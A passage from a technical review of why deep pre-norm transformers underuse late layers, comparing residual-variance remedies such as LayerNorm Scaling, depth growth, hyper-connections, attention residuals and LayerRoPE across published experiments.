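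Muhtar and colleagues also offer an averaging argument. If a token passes through $k$ experts with independent outputs of equal variance, and the layer averages them evenly, the output has $1/k$ the variance of a single expert. They call this a limiting intuition, since real experts train together and receive unequal weights. The measurements do not follow the formula closely, as the larger mixture, which uses 8 experts per token, had a smaller reduction in variance than the smaller one, which uses 4 plus one shared by all tokens.

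A difference in width may explain this. The smaller mixture has a residual stream width of 768, compared with 1,536 in its dense counterpart, while both larger models have a width of 2,048. With initial weights of the same standard deviation, a narrower model starts with smaller updates because each output entry sums fewer terms. Some of the sixfold reduction may therefore have existed before training.

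The usefulness score may also favor mixtures of experts. It tests whether one linear map can replace a layer, but a mixture applies different functions to different tokens, so a single map might fit the whole layer poorly even if each expert were exactly linear. The higher score could reflect the choice between experts rather than a larger contribution from each layer. The causal score does not depend on a linear fit, and it rose in both comparisons.

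### Variance compared with usefulness and perplexity

Muhtar and colleagues also tested scaled initialization in their 16-layer model. It cut the final variance by a third, from about 3,000 to 2,000, but the number of effective layers stayed at 13 and the loss was 2.71 instead of 2.70. *Variance Control via Weight Rescaling in LLM Pre-training* (2025) notes that there is no clear public benchmark showing that the GPT-2 version of scaled initialization works well in larger language models.

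The table lists all of their comparisons, with the loss converted to perplexity for the initialization test. In each comparison, an arrow points from the first setting to the second.

| Change | Last-layer variance | Effective layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0 → 0.1 | Falls | 12 of 16 → 13 of 16 | 15.63 → 14.83 |
| Weight decay 0.1 → 1.0 | Falls to below 25 | 13 of 16 → 11 of 16 | 14.83 → 15.55 |
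| Sequence length 256 → 2,048 | Falls | 11 of 16 → 13 of 16 | 18.51 → 14.51 |
| Sequence length 2,048 → 8,192 | Falls | 13 of 16 → 12 of 16 | 14.51 → 16.30 |
| Scaled initialization | About 3,000 → 2,000 | 13 of 16 → 13 of 16 | 14.9 → 15.0 |
| 16 sets of keys and values → 1 | Halves | 13 of 16 → 14 of 16 | 14.52 → 14.47 |
| Dense → experts, 0.4 billion per token | Falls sixfold | 14 of 16 → 15 of 16 | 17.56 → 15.89 |
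| Dense → experts, 1 billion per token | Falls threefold | 13 of 16 → 15 of 16 | 14.52 → 13.82 |
| 16 → 32 layers, same width | Rises | 13 of 16 → 18 of 32 | 13.65 → 13.47 |

In five of the nine comparisons, lower variance went with more effective layers and better predictions. In two others, variance fell but the models had fewer effective layers and worse predictions. Scaled initialization changed neither effective layers nor predictions by much, and adding layers raised the variance but improved predictions. Variance alone is therefore a poor guide to a model's quality, even among models from one study that differ in a single setting. The modified models of Srivastava and Kanan are a clear exception to the more common pattern, with higher variance and a lower loss.

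The test of scaled initialization is weak evidence against a causal role for variance, because scaled initialization reduced variance by only a third, while strong weight decay reduced it from thousands to below 25. The effect of scaled initialization may also depend on the length of the training sequences. With 4,096-token sequences, all 16 layers of the model with scaled initialization were effective, compared with 13 layers of the same model with ordinary initialization in the other experiments.

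A bad model can score well on usefulness, because the score compares a model's loss after replacing a layer to its original loss. The model that failed at a weight decay of 3.0 had 10 effective layers out of 16, or 63 percent, compared with 56 percent for the 32-layer model that made the best predictions in the depth experiment.

Wang and colleagues criticize how these scores combine layers. They found that the first few layers are important in almost every architecture and can dominate an average over the whole model, hiding differences between later layers. They therefore counted only pairs of layers from the last three quarters of the model. In a 32-layer pre-norm model, about 1 percent of the causal effects exceeded 0.45, and about 8 percent of the swaps changed the loss by more than 15 percent. Applying this count to the models of Muhtar and colleagues would show whether weight decay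 or sparsity strengthened the late layers, where the theory predicts the problem.

### A recipe for 32 layers

In their last experiment, Muhtar and colleagues combined the changes to see whether a 32-layer model could beat a 16-layer model of the same size. They trained on 10 billion tokens and averaged accuracy on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions. The accuracies of the first two models are inferred from other numbers in the paper. The 16-layer model in the depth experiment averaged 39.5 percent, and the naive 32-layer model scored half a point below the baseline.

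| Model | Average accuracy | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, width 2,048 | About 39.5% | 0.75 |
| 32 layers, width 1,536 | About 39.0% | 0.53 |
| With sequences of 4,096 tokens | 40.0% | 0.59 |
| With weight decay of 0.3 | 41.4% | 0.63 |
| With shared keys and values and a mixture of experts | 44.1% | 0.75 |

Sequences of 8,192 tokens gave diminishing returns, and a weight decay of 1.0 lowered both accuracy and usefulness, as in the separate experiments. The full recipe raised accuracy by 4.6 points over the 16-layer model and made 24 of the 32 layers effective, which is good evidence that the recipe works at this scale.

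The result is weaker evidence that variance was the reason, because Muhtar and colleagues judged the recipe by accuracy and usefulness. The last step added 2.7 of the 5.1 points gained over the naive 32-layer model, and it changed the number of parameters most. They describe all the models as having 1.2 billion parameters, but they list the final one with 64 experts of width 1,120 in each of 32 layers, with 8 active per token. If each expert has the usual three weight matrices, the experts alone contain about 7.7 billion parameters, and only about 1.2 billion of the whole model's parameters act on any one token. A comparison with a dense model would need to be at equal total size, and a 16-layer mixture of experts would show how much of the gain depends on depth.

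### Models that grow during training

Depth-grown models allow a cleaner comparison in one respect, because the finished model has the same architecture and size as the ordinary one. Kapl and colleagues started with 4 layers and repeatedly inserted 4 more in the middle. Each new layer began as a copy of an existing one, including the optimizer's record of past gradients, and then trained separately. Later stages lasted longer. A 1.7-billion-parameter model had all 24 layers for only about the last 39 percent of its 200,000 training steps, which cut training computation by 23 percent.

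They tested two ways of choosing the layers to copy. MIDAS, an earlier method, copies the middle block of four layers. Their own variant, LIDAS, copies the four layers around the exact middle of the model, which can belong to two blocks. At 1.7 billion parameters, average accuracy on math word problems rose from 13.8 percent for the ordinary model to 16.1 percent with MIDAS and 18.6 percent with LIDAS. Held-out loss was nearly the same for all three models, at 1.96 or 1.97. The gains were less consistent at 360 million parameters, where MIDAS did slightly worse than the ordinary model on a set of simple reasoning tasks.

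Growing the models also changed where the computation took place. For each layer, Kapl and colleagues trained a small map from the residual stream to a prediction, and tested these predictions on a task that requires tracking the values of variables. The ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18 of 24, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also harmed the grown models more than the ordinary one.

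Their layers took on repeating roles within each block of four. The attention update was smallest relative to the residual stream in the first layer of a block and largest in the fourth. Skipping the second layer disturbed later computation most, and the third layer used the output of almost all earlier layers. Swapping whole middle blocks did little damage. Reversing four consecutive layers did much more, especially when those layers spanned two blocks. In the ordinary model, swapping blocks of several layers quickly lowered accuracy.

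Muhtar and colleagues' permutation score might not detect this difference, because it swaps single layers, which did little harm to either kind of model outside the first layers. A version that swapped blocks of four layers would wrongly rate the grown model's middle layers as more redundant than the other model's.

*From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) later made the connection with variance by comparing grown models with looped ones, which run the same layers several times. In both kinds, the residual stream's norm grew substantially more slowly than in the ordinary model, and both relied more on late layers. All the models in the table run 24 layers for each token.

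| Model | Different layers | Growth of the norm | Held-out loss | Accuracy on simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | Fastest | 1.96 | 34.6% |
| Grown with LIDAS | 24 | Slower | 1.96 | 48.0% |
| First and last 4 layers separate, middle 4 run four times | 12 | Slower | 2.05 | 39.9% |
| 4 layers run six times | 4 | Slower | 2.12 | 33.8% |

The comparison between the ordinary and the grown model supports the link between slower variance growth and better use of depth. The looped models show that these two properties do not guarantee a lower loss. Their smaller number of parameters explains much of the difference in loss, but the looped model with 12 different layers also had a higher loss (2.05) than an ordinary 12-layer model (2.01). It did better on the reasoning tasks, scoring 39.9 percent compared with 35.4 percent.

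Repetition could slow variance growth and separately improve the use of late layers, without one effect causing the other. In a looped model, every pass uses the same weights and gains, so later passes cannot write larger updates by having larger weights. Grown layers start as copies and may keep some of this restriction. Repetition may also teach the model a procedure it can reapply at each block, which would make late layers useful whatever the norm of the residual stream. An experiment that grew a model and then kept its variance at the ordinary level could test whether the better use of late layers depends on slower variance growth.

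Later work supports the saving in computation more clearly than the change in how models use depth. *InfiX-V1* (2026) grew mixture-of-experts models once during training by copying layers, and reached the same loss as training from scratch with about 20 percent less computation, including that spent before the growth. Interposing the copied layers between existing ones gave no clear gain over stacking them.

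*Growing to See* (2026) tested growing the depth of vision transformers during training. In its large ViT-H models, three growth methods, including MIDAS and LIDAS, strengthened the effect of the earliest layers on the rest of the network. Bypassing many of the layers in the later half had less effect than before, the opposite of what Kapl and colleagues found in language models. The results may differ because *Growing to See* measured the relative change in the residual stream, while Kapl and colleagues measured changes in later layers' updates and in predictions. The training task may also matter, since an image model does not have to predict the next token from its last layer.

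## Changing the normalization or the residual connection

If variance growth makes late layers redundant, designs that limit the growth should benefit more from extra depth, and designs that speed it up should benefit less. Researchers have trained models of both kinds, as well as models that replace the residual stream's plain addition with something more flexible.

### LayerNorm Scaling on paper

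LayerNorm Scaling (LNS), the remedy that Sun and colleagues propose, shrinks what both sublayers of layer $l$ read:

$$\hat h_l = h_l + \mathrm{Attn}_l\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt l}\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\right)\qquad h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt l}\,\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l)\right)$$

The factor is 1 in the first layer and 0.18 in the 32nd. Their recurrence for the variance then becomes

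$$\sigma_{l+1}^2=\sigma_l^2+\frac{\sigma_l}{\sqrt l}$$

If the variance starts at 1, each layer adds exactly 1, so $\sigma_l^2=l$. The variance is 33 after 32 layers, compared with 266 without the scaling, and 129 after 128 layers, compared with about 4,090. Sun and colleagues state only that the growth lies between linear and slightly below quadratic. If the correlation between the updates and the stream stays constant, LNS turns quadratic growth into linear growth.

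But LNS shrinks the updates as well as the stream. Suppose a layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input. In the recurrence, scaling makes layer 32's update 5.7 times smaller but reduces the standard deviation of the stream entering that layer only from 15.8 to 5.7, so the relative update size falls by about half. The result is similar for uncorrelated updates. If each layer writes one update, with variance 1 in the plain model, scaling reduces the relative size of the 32nd update from 0.18 to 0.08.

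Real sublayers may respond even more strongly. The MLPs in these models multiply two projections of their input, so their output shrinks roughly by a factor of $l$ instead of $\sqrt l$. In attention, queries and keys both shrink, so the attention scores become $l$ times smaller and attention spreads more evenly across tokens.

The Jacobian bound leads to the same conclusion. For LNS, Sun and colleagues give

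$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_1}\right\rVert\le\prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\left(1+\frac{A}{l\,\sigma_l}+\frac{B}{l^2\sigma_l^2}\right)$$

and say that it keeps growing with depth, so that fewer layers act as identity maps. With $\sigma_l=\sqrt l$, however, the product converges. For $A=1$ and $B=0$ it is about 7 at 64 layers and never exceeds about 9.2. Sun and colleagues took a bound that converges as the sign of identity-like layers in ordinary pre-norm models, so by their own criterion LNS does not help as long as the weights stay the same.

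Any benefit must therefore arise during training, which changes the scaling a lot. Srivastava and Kanan measured the product of the learned gain and the fixed factor in a 24-layer LNS model with 1.3 billion parameters. Before attention, this product never fell below about 0.75 of its first-layer value. The fixed factor is 0.20 at layer 24, so the last layer's gain must have grown to at least 3.7 times the first layer's. Before the MLPs, the product fell and then rose again with depth.

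### LayerNorm Scaling in training

Sun and colleagues trained models of four sizes with the same settings, changing only the normalization.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Perplexity, pre-norm | Perplexity, LNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2.2 billion | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| 250 million | 3.9 billion | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| 350 million | 6.0 billion | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| 1 billion | 8.9 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 |

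They also trained models from 60 million to 7 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each. LNS gave a lower loss at every size, reducing it from 2.69 to 2.50 at 7 billion parameters. That model saw only about three tokens per parameter, so this gap comes from early in training. LNS also lowered perplexity from 20.62 to 19.57 in a 0.5-billion-parameter model with the Qwen2.5 architecture.

After fine-tuning on common-sense questions, the 250-million-parameter LNS model averaged 43.1 percent accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 36.9 percent for pre-norm. Nearly half of that gain came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the pre-norm model scored 38 percent, worse than random guessing. At 1 billion parameters, LNS averaged 44.9 percent and pre-norm 43.0 percent.

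One side experiment gives an estimate of the noise. When the factor $1/\sqrt l$ is placed just before the normalization, the normalization divides it out again, so the model computes the same function as plain pre-norm. Its perplexity was 26.97, compared with 26.73 for plain pre-norm, so differences of about a quarter of a point may be chance. The gain of 0.97 from LNS at that size is well above this level. Scaling the outputs of attention and the MLP instead of their inputs is a more direct way to keep updates small, but it gave 26.53, a gain of only 0.20, which is within the noise.

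Scaled initialization makes the updates smaller only at the start of training. In the 130-million-parameter model, the final layer's variance rose to as much as 175 during training with or without scaled initialization, but only to about 25 with LNS. Scaled initialization still lowered perplexity to 26.04 at 130 million parameters and 20.98 at 250 million. These reductions were 71 and 60 percent of those from LNS. Most of the improvement from LNS therefore did not require a lower variance in the trained model.

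Combining scaled initialization with LNS gave no improvement over LNS alone. Perplexity was about the same at the smaller size (25.80) and worse at the larger one (20.79, compared with 20.35 for LNS alone). Sun and colleagues recommend dropping scaled initialization when using LNS. The combination likely fails to help because it makes the updates from late layers too small. In a 32-layer model, scaled initialization divides each update by 8 and LNS divides the last layer's by another 5.7, so the last layer's update starts at about 1/45 of its usual size.

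In an image model (ViT-S), putting the factor in its usual position lowered accuracy from 67.9 to 66.4 percent. Scaling the sublayers' outputs instead raised accuracy to 68.8 percent and cut the variance of deep layers from over 3,000 to under 150. The best place for the factor thus differs between image and language models, which does not follow from the variance argument.

Sun and colleagues also report that deleting late layers hurt the LNS model more than the pre-norm model, and that the damage was spread more evenly over the layers. This is direct evidence of less redundancy, though only at 130 million parameters. Their other evidence is harder to interpret. They state that most layers had an angular distance above 0.6 from their neighbors, but a distance of 0.6 is a turn of 108 degrees, which requires an update that is longer than the stream and points against it.

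### Fixing the size of each update

Instead of shrinking the input, *Peri-LN* (2025) normalizes each sublayer's output as well:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Norm}\big(f(\mathrm{Norm}(h))\big)$$

where $f$ is attention or the MLP. If the normalized output has a nearly constant variance $\beta_0$, each sublayer adds about $\beta_0$ to the variance of the stream, and the growth is linear. This leaves out the covariance between update and stream, and it holds $\beta_0$ fixed although the output normalization has a gain of its own. In the 1.3-billion-parameter Peri-LN model of Srivastava and Kanan, the output gains of the last layer were up to three times those of the first, so the variance of its updates may have been up to nine times as large.

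Evidence for better performance is mixed. In the 130-million-parameter comparison by Sun and colleagues, Sandwich-LN, essentially the same design, reached a perplexity of 26.51, and any improvement could be due to chance. Srivastava and Kanan tuned the learning rate for each design and found a clearer benefit. At 1.3 billion parameters, Peri-LN averaged 51.6 percent on eight benchmarks, compared with 48.0 percent for pre-norm.

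Figliolia and Millidge go further and let the model set the relative update size directly. Their norm-agnostic network stores the direction of the stream and its length separately. With $\rho_l$ for the root mean square of the stream, the update is

$$h_{l+1}=h_l+\rho_l\,\alpha_l\,m_l\,\hat u_l$$

Here $\hat u_l$ is the part of the sublayer's output orthogonal to the stream, rescaled to length $\sqrt d$, and $\alpha_l$ is the learned limit on the relative update size. The gate $m_l$ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the direction of the stream. The relative update size is exactly $\alpha_l m_l$, whatever the length of the stream. The stream's length affects only how sharp the final predictions are.

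They compared this design with a baseline in mixture-of-experts models of 18 to 40 layers, each with 900 million parameters, of which each token uses 150 million. The norm-agnostic models had a lower training loss at every depth, with the largest gains in the deepest models. On HellaSwag, accuracy rose from 50.8 to 51.7 percent at 18 layers and from 51.5 to 53.4 percent at 40. The total angle through which the layers turned the stream grew about linearly with the number of layers in the norm-agnostic models, and more slowly in the baseline. If the updates had kept their initial relative sizes of $1/\sqrt l$, the total would have grown only as $\sqrt L$, so training seems to have enlarged the late updates.

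The norm of the residual stream in the 18-layer norm-agnostic model was also about 120 times smaller than in the baseline. The layers do not receive this norm as input, so its reduction cannot itself have helped them. The results support the narrower claim that late layers benefit from controlling the relative size of their updates. The design also adds gates and removes the parallel part of each update, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed.

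### Ten designs at the same size

DepthBench, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues built in 2026, tests whether a design can turn extra layers into a better model. At about 400 million parameters, they traded width for depth, from 16 layers of width 1,216 to 70 layers of width 640. They searched for the best learning rate of each design and compared ten of them:

- ordinary pre-norm;
- Sandwich-LN and LNS;
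- DeepNorm and KEEL, post-norm designs that multiply the stream by a constant before adding each update;
- hyper-connections and a constrained version, mHC, which keep several residual streams;
- full and block attention residuals, which let a layer weight earlier outputs;
- MoDA, in which attention can also read keys and values from earlier layers.

As depth increased, pre-norm got worse, while hyper-connections and full attention residuals improved steadily. LNS, Sandwich-LN, DeepNorm, KEEL and MoDA gained little or did best at a shallow or intermediate shape. The table gives validation losses and the shares of causal and permutation scores above the thresholds that Wang and colleagues set for the last three quarters of a 32-layer model.

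| Design | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers | Causal scores above 0.45 | Permutation scores above 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 2.759 | 2.782 | About 1% | About 8% |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | About 16% | About 46% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | About 7% | About 35% |

The two successful designs kept improving up to 70 layers. Part of the gain could come from narrower models using a smaller share of their parameters for the embedding and output matrices, which leaves more for the layers. But the trend persisted when Wang and colleagues fixed the layers' combined size at 300 million parameters and let the total shrink. At 1.6 billion parameters, full attention residuals also benefited from depth, but hyper-connections did not clearly benefit. All designs at that size used one learning rate without a search, and hyper-connections seem to be sensitive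 to it. One hyper-connections run at 500 million parameters failed with exploding gradients.

The scores separate pre-norm from the other two designs but do not rank those two correctly. Full attention residuals had more high scores than hyper-connections but also a higher loss at both depths.

Deleting single layers was even less informative. Wang and colleagues removed one layer at a time and measured accuracy on ARC-Easy. The pre-norm and hyper-connection models gave similar curves, although only one of these designs gains from extra layers. In both, accuracy fell sharply when the first layer was removed and only modestly for most later layers. A layer can therefore look removable even in a design that uses its depth well. Full attention residuals were sensitive to more deletions, especially of the first and last layers.

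### Learned weights on earlier updates

In a pre-norm model, every layer reads the same running sum, in which each earlier update has a weight of 1. *Hyper-Connections* (2024), from ByteDance, replaces the single stream with several. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) describes three maps per sublayer. With the $n$ streams as the rows of a matrix $X_l$, the update has the form

$$X_{l+1}=H_l^{\mathrm{res}}X_l+(H_l^{\mathrm{post}})^{\top}f_l(H_l^{\mathrm{pre}}X_l)$$

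The read map $H^{\mathrm{pre}}$ combines the streams into one input, the write map $H^{\mathrm{post}}$ distributes the output over the streams, and the mixer $H^{\mathrm{res}}$ recombines the streams before the next sublayer. Each map has a fixed learned part and a part that depends on the token. An early update reaches a later sublayer through a chain of these maps, so its weight can differ between later sublayers.

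Attention residuals, a 2026 design from the Kimi team, remove the running sum. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input of layer $l$ as

$$a_l=\sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}\,v_i\qquad\qquad \alpha_{l,i}=\frac{\exp\left(q_l^{\top}\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\right)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1}\exp\left(q_l^{\top}\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_j)\right)}$$

where $v_0$ is the embedding, $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and $q_l$ is a learned query vector. (The index of $q$ is shifted by one here.) The weights are positive and sum to 1, so $a_l$ can never be longer than the longest vector in the mixture. Variance cannot build up with depth unless the individual outputs grow.

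But this bound does not explain the better results. Wang and colleagues start every query at zero, which gives all earlier outputs the same weight. Each layer then reads their average instead of their sum, and its normalization removes this difference in scale. So at the start of training, a model with full attention residuals makes the same predictions as a pre-norm model with the same weights, though the vectors its layers read are much shorter. Any advantage must come from the unequal weights it learns later.

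Hyper-connections start from nearly the same function as pre-norm, differing only in that the initial output weights are half as large. In the version that Wang and colleagues trained, the four streams begin as copies of the embedding, nothing mixes them, and each sublayer reads one stream and writes equally to all four. The streams therefore stay identical until training changes the mixing, read and write maps.

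Learned weights let each layer adjust the relative sizes of the earlier outputs it reads. Suppose a layer reads 64 uncorrelated outputs of equal length. In a plain sum, the latest output is about an eighth as long as the other 63 combined. If the layer's query gives the latest output a score 3 higher than the rest before the softmax, that output becomes 2.5 times as long as the others combined. Another layer can still give most of its weight to the embedding. A late update can therefore make up a large share of what a layer reads, without the layer that wrote it needing larger weights.

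### What the cheaper versions lose

Unconstrained mixing can amplify the streams from layer to layer, which makes training unstable. According to *cmHC* (2026), mHC addresses this by requiring the mixing matrices to be doubly stochastic, meaning that all entries are nonnegative and every row and column sums to 1. Such a matrix can average the streams but not amplify them.

In DepthBench, mHC did best at 24 layers and did not keep improving steadily with depth. Wang and colleagues multiplied all the mixing matrices along the depth of each model and computed the effective rank of the product, which is roughly the number of streams that stay distinct. The effective rank was 1.44 to 1.65 for mHC and 2.53 to 2.81 for hyper-connections, out of a maximum of four. Repeated averaging makes the streams alike, so the state at later layers no longer shows which stream an early update entered.

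*cmHC* also describes the opposite problem, in which individual mixing matrices often stay close to the identity, so the streams hardly interact. Both findings can hold in the same model. Suppose there are two streams and each mixing step keeps 99 percent of a stream and takes 1 percent from the other. Every matrix is almost the identity, yet only 27 percent of the initial difference between the streams remains after 64 sublayers. If each step takes 5 percent from the other stream, about 0.1 percent of the difference remains.

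*On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) reports that learned reading and writing helps by itself, as does unconstrained mixing. It also reports that the constraint, which controls the growth of the stream, reduces the gain from mixing, at least in this design.

Block attention residuals save memory by storing sums of several layers' outputs instead of every output. In DepthBench, their loss was lowest at 20 layers (2.715) and rose to 2.730 at 32. Wang and colleagues found that the model gave almost no weight to the running sum before the first block was complete. The first 8 layers of the 32-layer model therefore kept reading the embedding instead of building on one another, while in the 16-layer model this affected only the first 2. These early layers did little sequential work because of how the model weighted its inputs, not because the stream grew.

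Deeper models also need more computation than wider models of the same size. Processing a 4,096-token text took about 1.5 times as many operations in the deepest shape as in the widest, and more than twice as much memory for stored keys and values. Full attention residuals needed the most peak memory, and hyper-connections needed the most processor time.

### A design that widens the stream

LayerRoPE, the design of Srivastava and Kanan, derives the gains of all layers from one shared vector. Counting layers from 1, the gain is

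$$\gamma_l = e^{a}\,l^{\,b}\,R(\theta_l)\,\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is the shared vector, $a$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $R(\theta_l)$ rotates pairs of entries through angles that also depend on $l$. The model applies such a gain to what each sublayer reads and to what it writes, with separate parameters for attention and the MLP.

In the main experiments, $b$ started at −0.5 for both reading and writing, so the read factor initially had the same $1/\sqrt l$ decline as in LNS, and the written updates also shrank with depth. During training, the read factors still shrank with depth, but the exponents for writing became positive, so the write factors grew with depth. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, the last layer's write factor ended up 6 to 25 times the first layer's.

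Srivastava and Kanan trained five designs at sizes from 58 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on 80 tokens per parameter. They searched for each design's best learning rate at sizes up to 554 million parameters and extrapolated it to the largest size. LayerRoPE had the lowest loss at every size. They also trained a 6.7-billion-parameter version of each design on 11.7 billion tokens, using the same learning rate for all five.

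They then measured residual variance in 1.3-billion-parameter models from a separate set of runs, leaving out the first token. In the table, LNS is 1. Accuracy is the average over eight benchmarks in the main runs.

| Design | Residual variance | Accuracy, 1.3 billion | Loss, 6.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LNS | 1 | 50.9% | 2.464 |
| Pre-norm | 3.5 | 48.0% | 2.545 |
| LayerRoPE | 14 | 52.6% | 2.377 |

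Pre-norm, the design with the middle variance, performed worst. The design with lower variance did better, and the one with higher variance did better still. A larger change in variance does not predict a larger gain either. In the runs used for the variance measurements, adding LayerRoPE to pre-norm quadrupled the variance and lowered the best loss from 2.648 to 2.505. Adding it to Peri-LN multiplied the variance by 94 and lowered the loss from 2.584 to 2.511.

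Looped models are a more extreme case. In a 770-million-parameter looped model, the norm of the recurrent state reached about $10^9$ with LayerRoPE, compared with $10^3$ without it. LayerRoPE also lowered validation perplexity from 12.49 to 12.09.

The depth experiment is the most direct test of the claim about wasted layers. Srivastava and Kanan trained models of width 128 with 48 to 512 layers on 2.6 billion tokens each. LayerRoPE improved almost steadily up to 512 layers, while plain pre-norm stopped improving after 256 and got worse at 512. LNS and Peri-LN, which are meant to restrain variance, got worse beyond 96 layers, even at the best learning rate for each depth. They therefore stopped benefiting from depth sooner than plain pre-norm, which lets variance grow. The models were much narrower than practical ones, and all the runs used 256-token sequences and no weight decay.

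LayerRoPE combines scaling with rotation, which changes the direction of the gain vector but not its length. In a 134-million-parameter Peri-LN model, the full method lowered the loss by 0.047, scaling alone by 0.037, and rotation alone by 0.019. Part of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on the size of what LayerRoPE reads or writes.

Scaled initialization, LNS and LayerRoPE all make updates smaller at the start of training. All three improved on plain pre-norm in these experiments, although their final variance ranged from well below pre-norm's to four times as high. Perhaps it helps if layers' updates start small and grow during training, whatever happens to the stream's variance later. But this cannot fully explain the gains, because LayerRoPE improved results in looped and image models without any initial decline in update size across layers, and Muhtar and colleagues saw no gain from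 scaled initialization in their 16-layer model.

### Why results for LayerNorm Scaling disagree

Sun and colleagues found large gains from LayerNorm Scaling (LNS). Srivastava and Kanan found gains at normal depths but not at extreme ones, and Wang and colleagues found little benefit from depth. Kapl and colleagues found that LNS made late layers contribute less.

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the experiments test different things. Sun and colleagues compared LNS with pre-norm at the same shape, whereas DepthBench tests whether a design improves when it becomes deeper and narrower. A design can outperform pre-norm at every shape and still perform best at a shallow one.

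Learning rates probably explain more. DepthBench used AdamW, whose step size hardly depends on the size of the gradient. In an LNS model, a weight update of a given size in layer $l$ changes that layer's output by only about $1/\sqrt l$ as much as in a pre-norm model. Wang and colleagues found that LNS worked best at five times the usual learning rate. At that rate, the larger steps offset the reduction at layer 25, and earlier layers learn faster than they would in a pre-norm model at the usual rate. The best multiple depends on the setup. Srivastava and Kanan found that LNS and pre-norm had the same best rate at 58 million parameters, but that the best rate for LNS was twice that for pre-norm from 134 to 554 million.

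Sun and colleagues used the same learning rate for all designs, which was 0.001 for models of up to 350 million parameters. Srivastava and Kanan swept the learning rate at 134 million parameters with a larger training budget, and found that the best rates were 0.008 for pre-norm and 0.016 for LNS. Sun and colleagues may therefore have compared two undertuned models, and the gains they report could be different if each model were trained at its best rate.

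The tests of layer use are the most vulnerable to this problem. Wang and colleagues measured angular distances in models trained at a learning rate of 0.002, a fifth of the best rate for LNS. At that rate, the late streams of the LNS model were about as similar to one another as those of the pre-norm model. They note that the learning rate strongly affects this analysis. If Kapl and colleagues also kept the baseline's rate, the weak late layers they found may be an effect of LNS on an undertrained model, in which the gains have not yet grown enough to offset the scaling.
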